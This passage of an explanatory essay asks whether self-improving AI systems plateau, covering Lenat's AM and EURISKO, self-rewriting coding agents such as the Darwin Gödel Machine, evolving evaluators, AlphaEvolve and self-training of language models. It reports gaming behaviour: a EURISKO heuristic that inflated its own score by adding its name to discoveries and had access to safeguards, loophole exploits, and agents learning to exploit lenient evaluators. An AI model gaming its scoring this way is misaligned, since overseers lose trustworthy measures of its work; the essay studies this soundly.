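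The third condition is a feedback loop of the kind Good had in mind, although the society only gets more attempts and never becomes better at choosing what to try. In the model, a long period of stagnation can precede rapid growth without any change in the rules, because a society with few resources makes so few attempts that it rarely finds the additions that would let it make more.

However, the model assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute. Each extra digit of needs raises the maximum income by one unit, however long the string is, so larger problems never bring diminishing returns. Real technology may not work like this, especially if discoveries take more research effort as a field matures. Winters and Charbonneau suggest that future work vary the payoffs to study when open-ended growth might stagnate. The simulated societies also never trade, fight or learn from one another, so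 a collapse is final. In human history, other societies have often preserved and built on the knowledge of those that fell.

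## Why did AM and EURISKO run out of discoveries?

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote two programs that focused on choosing what to try, unlike Winters and Charbonneau's simulated societies. AM used rules of thumb to decide which mathematical ideas to explore, and its successor, EURISKO, could also revise the rules.

### From sets to primes

Lenat (1976), in *AM*, started the program with 115 simple concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept was a frame, meaning a record with about 25 labelled slots for such things as its definition, examples, generalisations and estimated worth. Most slots were empty at first. AM also kept an agenda, a list of tasks ranked by the strength of the reasons for doing them, and repeated three steps:

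1. Take the top task, such as finding examples of some concept.
2. Gather the heuristics attached to that concept and to more general ones.
3. Run them. They may fill in slots, create new concepts, or add tasks to the agenda, with reasons.

AM had no target theorem. It simply tried to spend its time on the most promising tasks.

AM got from sets to numbers by generalising equality. It looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. One of its heuristics was to generalise a concept whose examples are rare, so AM loosened equality into "has the same length as". It then used an operation called CANONIZE to find a way to rewrite lists so that two lists have the same length exactly when their rewritten forms are equal. Replacing every element with the symbol T achieves this. Any list of three things becomes (T T T), and Lenat named these collections of Ts "numbers".

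Operations on collections now worked as arithmetic. For example, replacing each T in (T T T) with (T T) and merging the results gives six Ts, which is 3 × 2. AM also arrived at multiplication in three other ways, and this coincidence raised its estimate of multiplication's worth. Another heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which led AM to factors and divisors.

AM then looked at extreme cases, such as numbers with very few divisors. It found no numbers with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one divisor, 24 numbers with two, and 11 with three. All 11 were perfect squares, and their square roots all seemed to have exactly two divisors. AM raised the worth of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600, and the user told it to call them primes. It later conjectured that every number above 1 has a unique prime factorisation. AM could not prove anything, and on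 its own it found no mathematics that people didn't already know.

Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of known concepts and theorems in one hour. But its performance got steadily worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. In number theory it never mastered remainders or exponentiation, and progress stopped. However, the runs used only a couple of hours of processor time.

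In his thesis, Lenat blamed AM's heuristics. The general ones still worked when AM moved from sets to numbers, but it also needed heuristics suited to the new concepts and had difficulty creating any. Lenat described heuristics as often "merely compiled hindsight", which a program entering a new field does not yet have.

### Rules that change rules

The obvious remedy was to let the program explore heuristics too. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a system in which every heuristic is itself a concept with slots, so heuristics can modify other heuristics.

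In one case, EURISKO had used a heuristic many times, so a second heuristic led it to generalise the first. It made a copy with "or" in place of "and" in the conditions for applying it. These conditions were met more often, but the copy was not relevant any more often. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. After a trial, it kept two, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, because the new rule saves effort in later searches for heuristics.

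Learned rules could help a great deal. In a simulation of evolving animals, EURISKO identified which changes tended to occur together in improved animals, and then made those changes together. Lenat reports rapid progress with mutation guided this way, compared with almost none with random mutation.

EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. EURISKO simulated battles, compared winning fleets with losing ones, and turned the differences into design rules that guided its next changes. It started with a fleet of 20 large ships, much like those most human players entered, and ended with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. The final fleet also included one tiny ship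 that was almost impossible to hit, based on a lifeboat that had survived round after round of a simulated battle.

This fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982. Many of the old designs were now illegal or useless, but most of the general heuristics still worked, such as a preference for designs that are nearly extreme.

Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

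EURISKO won with Lenat's help. After about every 12 hours of running time, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the win and EURISKO with about 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. Because a human expert did part of the evaluation, the wins are poor evidence of how far the program could have improved unaided.

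Heuristics in EURISKO could get high scores without being useful. One new heuristic quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat eventually found that whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat had to put a small part of the code where they could not modify it. The program could also edit the code that controlled its overall search, where an improvement might have mattered most, but Lenat writes that this "always resulted in bugs".

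EURISKO showed the clearest signs of exhaustion in two subjects, the fleet game and mathematics. In the fleet game, it ran out of things to try, and its agenda shrank until the program merged it with the agenda for games in general. In mathematics, it produced 200 interesting concepts in about 500 hours of running, including 11 valuable new heuristics. But none of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had lacked. Lenat thought this might be because mathematicians had already explored these subjects thoroughly, or because EURISKO represented its mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

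### Small changes to short programs

For years, EURISKO tried to create heuristics by modifying old ones, but the results were almost always useless. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown traced the problem to representation, the format in which a program stores its ideas.

AM defined each concept as a short program in the language Lisp that tested whether something was an example of the concept. The definition of "set of sets" checks that an object is a set and that all its elements are sets. Changing "set" to "list" gives a test for lists of lists, another sensible concept. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so many mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp. A small change to one often gives another, so good candidates in AM's search landscape had many good neighbours.

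Heuristics were hard to improve through small changes because their code was long. Each had an IF part and a THEN part, many of which ran to more than a page, and a small change to a page of code usually breaks it. AM had run into the same problem as its concepts built on one another and their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page.

Lenat solved this by dividing each heuristic among dozens of slots with narrow purposes, such as specifying what to print at the end. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same kinds of change began to produce many useful heuristics. This is the best evidence that representation mattered, but it was not a controlled experiment, because Lenat also changed other things during his six years of work on the program.

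This explanation is compatible with the one in Lenat's thesis. AM lacked heuristics for number theory, and its format made them very hard to find. A better format is not a permanent fix either. EURISKO added about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found, and Lenat expected the program to bog down if the set of slots could not keep growing.

### A step that worked only once

Ken Haase of MIT rebuilt Lenat's programs as a system called Cyrano. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1986) argues that a good starting format only partly explains AM's success. Multiplication was one small change away from AM's starting definitions, and divisors were five away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. AM also had a growing vocabulary, in which each discovery became a building block for others. A hundred concepts can be combined in 10,000 ordered pairs. If every result becomes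 a concept, the next round has about 100 million pairs.

Haase's second paper, *Discovery Systems* (1987), points out that this cycle continues only if a program can work on its own output. CANONIZE could not, because it recognised only a few simple ways in which lists can differ, such as the order of their elements, and collections of identical Ts have too little structure to differ in those ways. AM used CANONIZE once, to get from sets to numbers, and had no comparable way to get from numbers to something new.

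Cyrano's version of CANONIZE produces whole classes, such as all lists with five elements. Haase hoped that the program would later group these classes again to reach ideas such as modular arithmetic. As of 1987 it had not done so, so its results don't show whether a closed cycle prevents a plateau. Haase did not expect a closed cycle to be enough. As the vocabulary grows, most combinations lead nowhere, so the program must also revise how it chooses among them.

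### Three lessons from one failure

Lenat concluded that programs like AM and EURISKO need vast knowledge. He and Brown had called knowledge acquisition the recognised bottleneck in building large AI programs, and said that finding a suitable representation was an equally serious part of that bottleneck. Lenat later built Cyc, an enormous hand-made store of general knowledge. He originally intended it to assist EURISKO, according to the programmer White_Flame in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Broad knowledge could help a program reject senseless changes without testing them, and language models now supply some of it. But EURISKO's Traveller wins are partly evidence against Lenat's conclusion, because he thought the program's lack of common sense had helped by leaving it with few preconceptions about what a good fleet should look like.

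Yudkowsky instead emphasised that EURISKO's self-improvement loop was weak. EURISKO could revise even the rules that revised its rules, which he considered a more complete loop than evolution or human thought. But its changes came from blind variation or simple rules, and each improvement led, on average, to fewer than one further improvement (k below one in his nuclear-pile comparison), so the process died out. On this reading, EURISKO's failure is no reason to expect a system with much better judgment to fail too. However, the value of k is only an inference from the outcome, because Lenat did not report how many further improvements each heuristic led to.

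Some researchers conclude more broadly that every self-improving program will eventually stop improving. According to Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, they call the belief in unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy" and cite AM and EURISKO most often as examples. Hall agrees that every attempt up to then had stalled. He also presents two general arguments for their view: no known animal, humans included, shows runaway growth in its own intelligence, and a system that learns quickly needs strong built-in assumptions, which restrict what it can learn.

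Hall nevertheless doubts that the failures generalise, because they may all come from systems below some threshold of ability. Chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, but that is no evidence about what a more capable species could build. Evolution faced the same problem as AM, because every new structure gives it a larger space to search. Yet it did not stall at single-celled life. Hall's main example is the scientific community. One scientist may be stuck with the wrong assumptions, but others can try different ones, and Hall sees no upper limit on what science as a whole can learn.

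If Hall is right about science, unlimited improvement is possible but may be slow. He expects self-improvement to take off only with a community of AIs as capable as research scientists, and more gradually than others had imagined.

EURISKO's failure refutes the claim that a program able to rewrite its own rules is bound to take off, since one counterexample is enough. It is much weaker evidence about why the program stalled. More knowledge, better heuristics or more computing time might each have kept it going. Lenat admitted that his explanation was circular, because he had derived his conditions for success from the same runs he used them to explain. A general law about self-improving programs would need many independent cases, but AM and EURISKO had the same author and much the same design.

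The documentation is also thin. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained in *AM* that the program's techniques were "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. Even the route to primes is uncertain. In Haase's 1987 account, AM notices that some factorisations are pairs, and there is no mention of the search for numbers with few divisors. The forum post *Let's reimplement EURISKO* found essentially no follow-up work. Lenat never published EURISKO's code, but White_Flame found it in a Stanford archive in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. seveno4's *EURISKO* provides a version that runs on Medley Interlisp, a revival of the programming environment Lenat used. Researchers can now try running EURISKO for much longer, without anyone removing its bad heuristics.

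## Do AI agents that rewrite themselves plateau?

EURISKO could edit the code that controlled its own search, but the edits always caused bugs. Language models write code far better than EURISKO did, so an agent built around one can often rewrite itself and still work. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experiment from 2025, 51.3% of the rewritten agents could still edit code. That is enough to keep a search going for weeks, and several teams have run such searches and recorded their progress.

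### What changes and what stays fixed

An agent here is a language model plus the ordinary code around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness contains the prompts, the tools, the memory and the rules for when to retry or stop. Chen and colleagues consider editing the harness the most concrete way for an agent to rewrite itself, because the harness is open to inspection and change, even by the agent. Most of these systems repeat the same loop:

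1. Pick an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. Have it read the records of its past test runs and propose a change to its own harness.
3. Have it make the change, which produces a new agent.
4. Score the new agent on a benchmark.
5. Store it if it still works, and go back to step 1.

The language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the benchmark stay the same throughout, and the rule for picking agents from the archive usually does too. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) therefore treats the agent's code and the archive as the part of the system that can change, and the model and the test feedback as outside resources. An agent can learn to get more out of its model, for instance by attempting a task several times and choosing the best result, but the model still limits what those attempts can contain.

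### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from Darwin and from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help (*Goedel Machines*). Such proofs can't be produced in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* uses test results instead. Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with one simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and rewriting whole files. They ran the self-rewriting loop for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

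On SWE-bench, where agents change real software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark it rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain almost a third smaller. Some shrinkage is normal when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores.

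The changes looked like sensible engineering. Agents learned to view a file by line range, to replace one passage instead of rewriting the whole file, and to have a model choose among several attempted solutions.

Progress on SWE-bench was uneven. At iterations 4 and 56, a new version in the best agent's line of descent scored below its parent but later led to one that beat all its predecessors. The agents were therefore still improving in the last third of the run. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have produced further gains. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

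They also ran restricted versions of the system, which did worse:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: always edits the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without an archive, the search barely improved on SWE-bench and finished with the same score it started with on Polyglot. A harmful edit handicapped every later version because the search could not return to an earlier version. The greedy search did better, but it could not explore a line of descent that got worse before it got better. Both searches seem to have been stuck near a local optimum, and an archive helped here much as it did in POET.

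The version without self-modification, in which the original agent made every change, bears most directly on recursive self-improvement. Its gains came early and then tapered off, but it still gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. So about 60% of the improvement required no improvement in the agent making the edits. The remainder suggests that agents that code better are also better at editing themselves. Only 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code in the version without self-modification, compared with 51.3% in the full system. The ten-point gap on Polyglot is unlikely to be luck, since three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

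How much a harness helps depends on the model inside it. The harness that evolved on SWE-bench raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. The harness that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Many of the changes in the Polyglot harness may have compensated for weaknesses particular to o3-mini.

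### Rating an agent by its descendants

The Darwin machine is more likely to edit agents that score well and have few descendants. This assumes that agents that code well also produce descendants that code well. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption by comparing each agent's rating with the best score among its descendants. On SWE-bench, the correlation for the Darwin machine was only 0.29.

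Their own system pools the results of a whole family. An agent's rating is the number of tasks that it and all its descendants have passed, divided by the number they have attempted. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants pass 12 of 30, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 18 of 30. A has the better score of its own, but B has the better rating, 55% against 45%, so the search is more likely to build on B. This rating had a correlation of 0.78 with the descendants' best score. (These figures give more weight to ratings based on more tests. Without the weighting, the advantage on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.41.)

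The Huxley machine also tests agents one task at a time, so it can drop a poor one early. Wang and colleagues gave both machines the same starting agent and 800 single-task tests on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. The starting agent solved 40% of the tasks, the Darwin machine's best agent 53.3% and the Huxley machine's best 56.7%, so the two best agents differed by two tasks. The Huxley machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin machine 1,231. Better selection got the search to a similar level with less processor time, which is useful but is weak evidence that it can take the search much further.

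A longer run used 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks, and performance rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On non-overlapping tasks from a related benchmark, the same agent improved from 34.8% to 40.1%. The long run used ten times as many tests as the short run but produced a smaller gain. This could reflect diminishing returns, but it could also reflect the long run's higher starting score and different set of tasks.

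### Letting the agent change how it improves

In the Darwin machine, a hand-written component that the agents cannot edit determines what each agent should try to change. *Hyperagents* identifies this as a bottleneck. It matters less in coding than in other fields, because the coding test also selects for skill at self-editing.

A hyperagent puts the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, which can edit all of itself. On Polyglot, its median score on the search tasks over five runs rose from 14% to 34% after 80 iterations, about the same as for the Darwin machine, whose improvement procedure is fixed. Making the procedure editable did not raise the level reached in the one field where the fixed procedure already worked.

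It helped much more in other fields. The hyperagents learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and to write reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot. After 100 iterations, the best agents correctly predicted 71% of the decisions on unseen papers. When the original improvement procedure was frozen, the median was 0%. This comparison exaggerates the difference. The starting agent scored 0% only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right one.

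The improved procedures also carried over to a new task. The researchers froze procedures that had evolved on paper-review and robotics tasks and gave each 50 attempts to build a grader for Olympiad-level mathematics. These graders reached a median accuracy of 63%, while the original procedure again produced nothing that worked. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave a gain of 62 percentage points, while transferring only the part that had done the earlier tasks gave a gain of 10. The evolved procedures kept records of which changes had helped and notes for later versions. One note records that a fix for an overly harsh paper reviewer went too far, so that the reviewer accepted 94% of papers, and proposes a more moderate rule to try next.

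This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a system got better at improving, but the gains did not compound much. Transferred hyperagents that kept rewriting themselves on the grading task for 200 iterations reached 64%, while those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred procedure helped early in the search but gave no clear advantage in the long run. A search with a frozen procedure had already reached 63% after 50 iterations.

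The search had nearly levelled off, but probably not at the highest achievable score. A run that started from a human-designed grader scoring 67% reached 70%. If that difference is real, better graders existed and the other searches had not found them. Those searches may have been stuck at a local optimum, or improving too slowly for it to show in 200 iterations. *Hyperagents* concludes that the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

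### Replacing the evaluator

All these systems use a fixed test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the evaluator improve alongside the agents. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

An evaluator that changes freely would make scores meaningless, since a rise could mean either a better agent or a more lenient judge. The Red Queen machine therefore divides the search into epochs:

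1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, the search breeds rival evaluators and scores them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that human experts have marked.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it has the better score on those examples. In a tie, the old evaluator stays.
4. After a change, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, and re-scores old agents only when the search returns to them.

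Step 3 compares evaluators using a deliberately low estimate of each one's accuracy, to allow for luck in small samples. A rival that got 9 of 10 examples right would count as about 64% accurate, while an evaluator that got 80 of 100 right would count as about 73%, so the rival would have to do well on more examples to rank higher.

Erasing the old scores was essential. In a control run that kept them, a new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the agents. To limit re-scoring, the checkpoints get further apart, for example after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tests. With this doubling, a run of 1,000 tests needs fewer than 2,000 repeat scorings, while changing the evaluator after every test could require about half a million.

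Iacob and colleagues compared the Red Queen search with a search that combined hyperagents with the Huxley machine's selection rule and kept its evaluators fixed. Both used the model GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. The fixed search relied on the benchmark's own tests, while the Red Queen search also used an evolving code reviewer, which it checked against patches that people had accepted or rejected. At equal cost, the two searches performed about equally well. The fixed search then found no better coder for the rest of its run, while the Red Queen search kept improving. On unseen tasks, the fixed search's best agent solved 75.0% and the Red Queen search's best agent solved 82.1%.

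The fixed search stalled because the test results no longer helped it find a better agent, and a different source of judgment got it moving again. It had not used up the benchmark, since its best agent still failed a quarter of the unseen tasks, or reached the model's limit, since the other search went further with the same model. The comparison does not separate the benefit of having a code reviewer from the benefit of replacing it as the search goes on.

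### Papers and proofs

The gains were largest in writing scientific papers, which no benchmark can score directly. Iacob and colleagues had a panel of four AI reviewers judge papers from each system. The panel accepted 21.8% of papers by the best writer from the fixed search. With nearly the same amount of computation for the search, the Red Queen machine produced a writer that had 38.8% accepted, or 1.78 times as many. The best writer the machine ever found had 40.5% accepted, or 1.86 times as many as the fixed search's writer, but finding it took about five times as much computation. The extra 1.7 points are well within the margin of error, so this search had also slowed sharply or stopped.

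Acceptance rates depended heavily on the reviewer, with one accepting 5% of the best writer's papers and another 86%. The Red Queen machine produced one of the four reviewers, but leaving that one out only lowers the ratio from 1.86 to about 1.7. No human reviewed the papers, so the result shows that the writers got better at satisfying a varied panel of AI reviewers, but not whether their papers were better science.

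The results for mathematical proofs were mixed. Three AI graders marked each proof out of 7:

| Prover | Search cost (million tokens) | Mean mark | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline designed by people | none | 4.07 | 55.0% |
| Fixed grader | 21.5 | 3.73 | 45.0% |
| Evolving grader, earlier agent | 37.9 | 3.73 | 45.0% |
| Evolving grader, later agent | 88.0 | 4.33 | 48.3% |

The earlier agent did no better than the one from the fixed search. The later agent had the best mean mark, mostly because it wrote more proofs that were nearly complete, but the human-designed pipeline earned full marks more often. The later agent's lead is smaller than the standard error of about 0.4, and it disappears without the Red Queen machine's own grader on the panel (4.03 against 4.08). The evolving grader agreed with human marks more often than the grader from the fixed search and took a third of the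 resources to find.

### When the score rises and the ability doesn't

A rising score can conceal a plateau if the agents are learning to exploit the evaluator, as EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic did.

The paper reviewer from the fixed search had this kind of weakness. It accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones, so a writer trained to get papers past it could have improved its score by sounding more like an AI. Iacob and colleagues responded by collecting the AI-written papers that each outgoing reviewer had accepted, and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. Those reviewers also had to match real conference decisions, so they could not do well by rejecting everything. The search ended with a reviewer that accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and still predicted 80% of the real decisions. However, the method treats every paper in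 the collection as wrongly accepted, even if some deserved acceptance.

The known answers keep the search from drifting in this way, but they also limit it. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator stays tied to what those answers can measure. If a grader agreed with the human marks on every example, no other grader could beat it, and the system would again have a fixed evaluator. They suggest keeping the known answers as a guardrail and adding other goals, as they did with the collected papers. How far this can go is unknown, and they describe their results as early and based on short runs.

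Chen and colleagues found the same dependence across the research they surveyed. They rank evaluators from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided judgment of its own work, and report that stronger evaluators went with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. Even a perfect checker can confirm only that a proof is valid; it can't determine which theorems are worth proving.

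### Improving how models are trained

Unlike the agents described so far, some systems change the training process itself. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, one agent edits a program that trains a small neural network to steer an optimisation method. It can change the network, the training procedure and the optimisation method. A second agent rewrites the first agent's instructions and its own. After 100 steps, starting from a deliberately naive program, the results outperformed the best human-designed methods on three kinds of optimisation problem. To save computation, the system scored each version after a short training run, so it could have discarded versions that learn slowly but end up better. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a version achieves. It cannot exceed 1, even if the methods could still become faster or more general.

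The Red Queen experiments included a similar task, in which agents wrote reward functions for training a four-legged robot. The search scored the agents on teaching the robot to walk, and Iacob and colleagues then tested whether they could also teach it to jump. With a fixed walking task, three of five searches produced a robot that jumped. When obstacles in the robot's path grew during the search, all five did, and the average score rose from 0.306 to 0.365. Making the task harder improved the results here, as changing the evaluator did elsewhere.

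Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the best-known case at industrial scale, uses the company's Gemini models to improve programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The models propose changes, the evaluator scores them, and an archive keeps the best correct programs while preserving variety through methods such as MAP-Elites. AlphaEvolve does not rewrite itself, but some of the programs it improves help train Gemini, so its improvements can give it better or cheaper models to work with.

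Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made one important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The routine therefore took up only about 5% of training time, and even eliminating it would have saved no more than that. Each target of this kind can yield only a small gain, so further gains require new targets. AlphaEvolve has found several. Google Cloud credits it with a scheduling method that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and Google DeepMind (2026) says it is helping to design the company's next generation of AI chips.

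Savings of this size are unlikely to compound, because a 1% cut in training time does little to help the next model find more savings. The engineers' time saved may matter more, since tuning such a routine took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

People still do much of the work of keeping these searches productive. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and one run tried about 2,500 designs. They usually started with a small run, then investigated why results on unseen data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was optimising before starting a larger one. The researchers, rather than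 AlphaEvolve, improved the evaluator over the course of such a project.

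## Do language models trained on their own output plateau?

The agents in the last section rewrote the code around a language model but left its weights alone. Developers can also change the weights by training a model on text that it wrote itself. The usual loop has three steps:

1. The model writes many answers to each question.
2. A selector picks out the better answers. It may be an answer key, a program or the model itself.
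3. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the selected ones, and the loop starts again.

This is another search process, in which the answers are the variations and the selector is the evaluator.

### Writing and checking

The loop can gain only while the selected answers are better, on average, than the ones the model usually writes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the generation-verification gap:

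gap = average score of selected answers − average score of all answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and then checks them itself. Forty are right, 30 contain mistakes it can spot, and 30 contain mistakes it can't. Rejecting the 30 it can spot raises the share of right answers from 40% to 57% (40 of 70), a gap of 17 percentage points. If training on the remaining 70 works perfectly, 57% of the next batch will be right, and the rest will contain only mistakes the model can't spot. Every answer will then pass the check, so the gap will be zero and the model will stop improving.

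An outside check could keep the model improving. Even if the check caught only a random tenth of the hidden mistakes in each round, accuracy would pass 90% after 19 more rounds.

Song and colleagues ran such a loop on school maths problems, using models with 7 to 72 billion parameters that judged their own answers. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. In single-round tests, models pretrained with more computing power could generally remove a larger share of their errors. But in the loop, the gap closed about as fast for large models as for small ones.

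The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point, because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either. Only the largest models could improve on small 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. For one of these models, selection raised accuracy from 9% to 26%.

A model can also select by vote, keeping the answer it gives most often. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found a positive gap of this kind on three test sets. But voting can lower accuracy on individual questions. If a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority of three samples is right 64.8% of the time. On a question it gets right only 40% of the time, voting reduces that to 35.2%. Training on the vote would make the model more consistent on both questions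 but more accurate only on the first.

### From self-judgment to outside checks

Early attempts at self-improvement mostly relied on the model's own judgment. In Self-Refine (2023), a model criticises its answer and rewrites it, without any training. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) say in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that its gains levelled off after a few iterations. They suspect that lasting self-improvement requires a model that can simulate its own operations. They also cite a 2024 finding that models often did worse after revising their reasoning without outside feedback. Self-rewarding models, also from 2024, grade their own answers and train on the grades. Song and colleagues note that gains in earlier work of this kind also levelled off within two or three rounds.

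Since then, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an approach popularised by OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. A program compares the final answer with a key, runs tests on code or checks a proof, and training reinforces whatever passes. Training no longer depends on the model's ability to detect its own mistakes, and it can continue for thousands of steps. These runs often level off too, but for a different reason.

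### Why the outputs narrow

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Entropy measures how spread out that distribution is:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible tokens. If four tokens are equally likely, H is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is 0.17. H is zero when the next token is certain.

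Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models on maths and programming without trying to preserve entropy. It fell sharply at the start of training and then drifted towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the lost entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. One formula fitted all the runs:

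R = −a·eᴴ + b

R is accuracy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and its training data. The quantity eᴴ is roughly the number of options the model is still choosing among, which is 4 in the first example above and about 1.2 in the second. So accuracy rises in proportion to the number of options eliminated, and it reaches its limit, b − a, when only one is left. Using the first 36 steps of a run, Cui and colleagues predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

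Entropy falls because training mostly reinforces choices the model already favours, making them even more likely. Rewarding a rare choice would increase entropy, but a reasonably good model is seldom rewarded for rare choices. Similarly, selection on Hillis's grid let one design take over, leaving little variation for selection to act on.

The ceiling, b − a, is inferred from a fitted curve, so it could be wrong if conditions change. Cui and colleagues got better results by limiting the updates that reduce entropy most. They attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy, not to reinforcement learning itself, and note that other models and kinds of training data show different patterns.

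Narrowing can also be useful in itself. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for low entropy improves its reasoning, even without telling it which answers are right. But a model's confidence can exceed its accuracy. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models that lost more entropy were also worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy.

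### New abilities or better aim?

If reinforcement learning mainly concentrates probability on answers the model could already produce, its gains must end once the model produces them reliably. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The following made-up model gets better by one measure and worse by the other:

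| | Success per try, problem A | Success per try, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more problems than the original models when given only a few tries, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. This held in maths, programming and visual reasoning. In one training run, the share of problems solved in a single try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 tries.

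Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a school maths test, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Lower entropy explains only part of the decline. When the researchers made a trained model's output as random as the original's, it still solved fewer problems at large k.

A later experiment also supports the view that training mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training. The original model could solve all 29 within 64 tries. Much of the benefit of short training runs came from learning the expected answer format, but sustained training also modestly improved reasoning.

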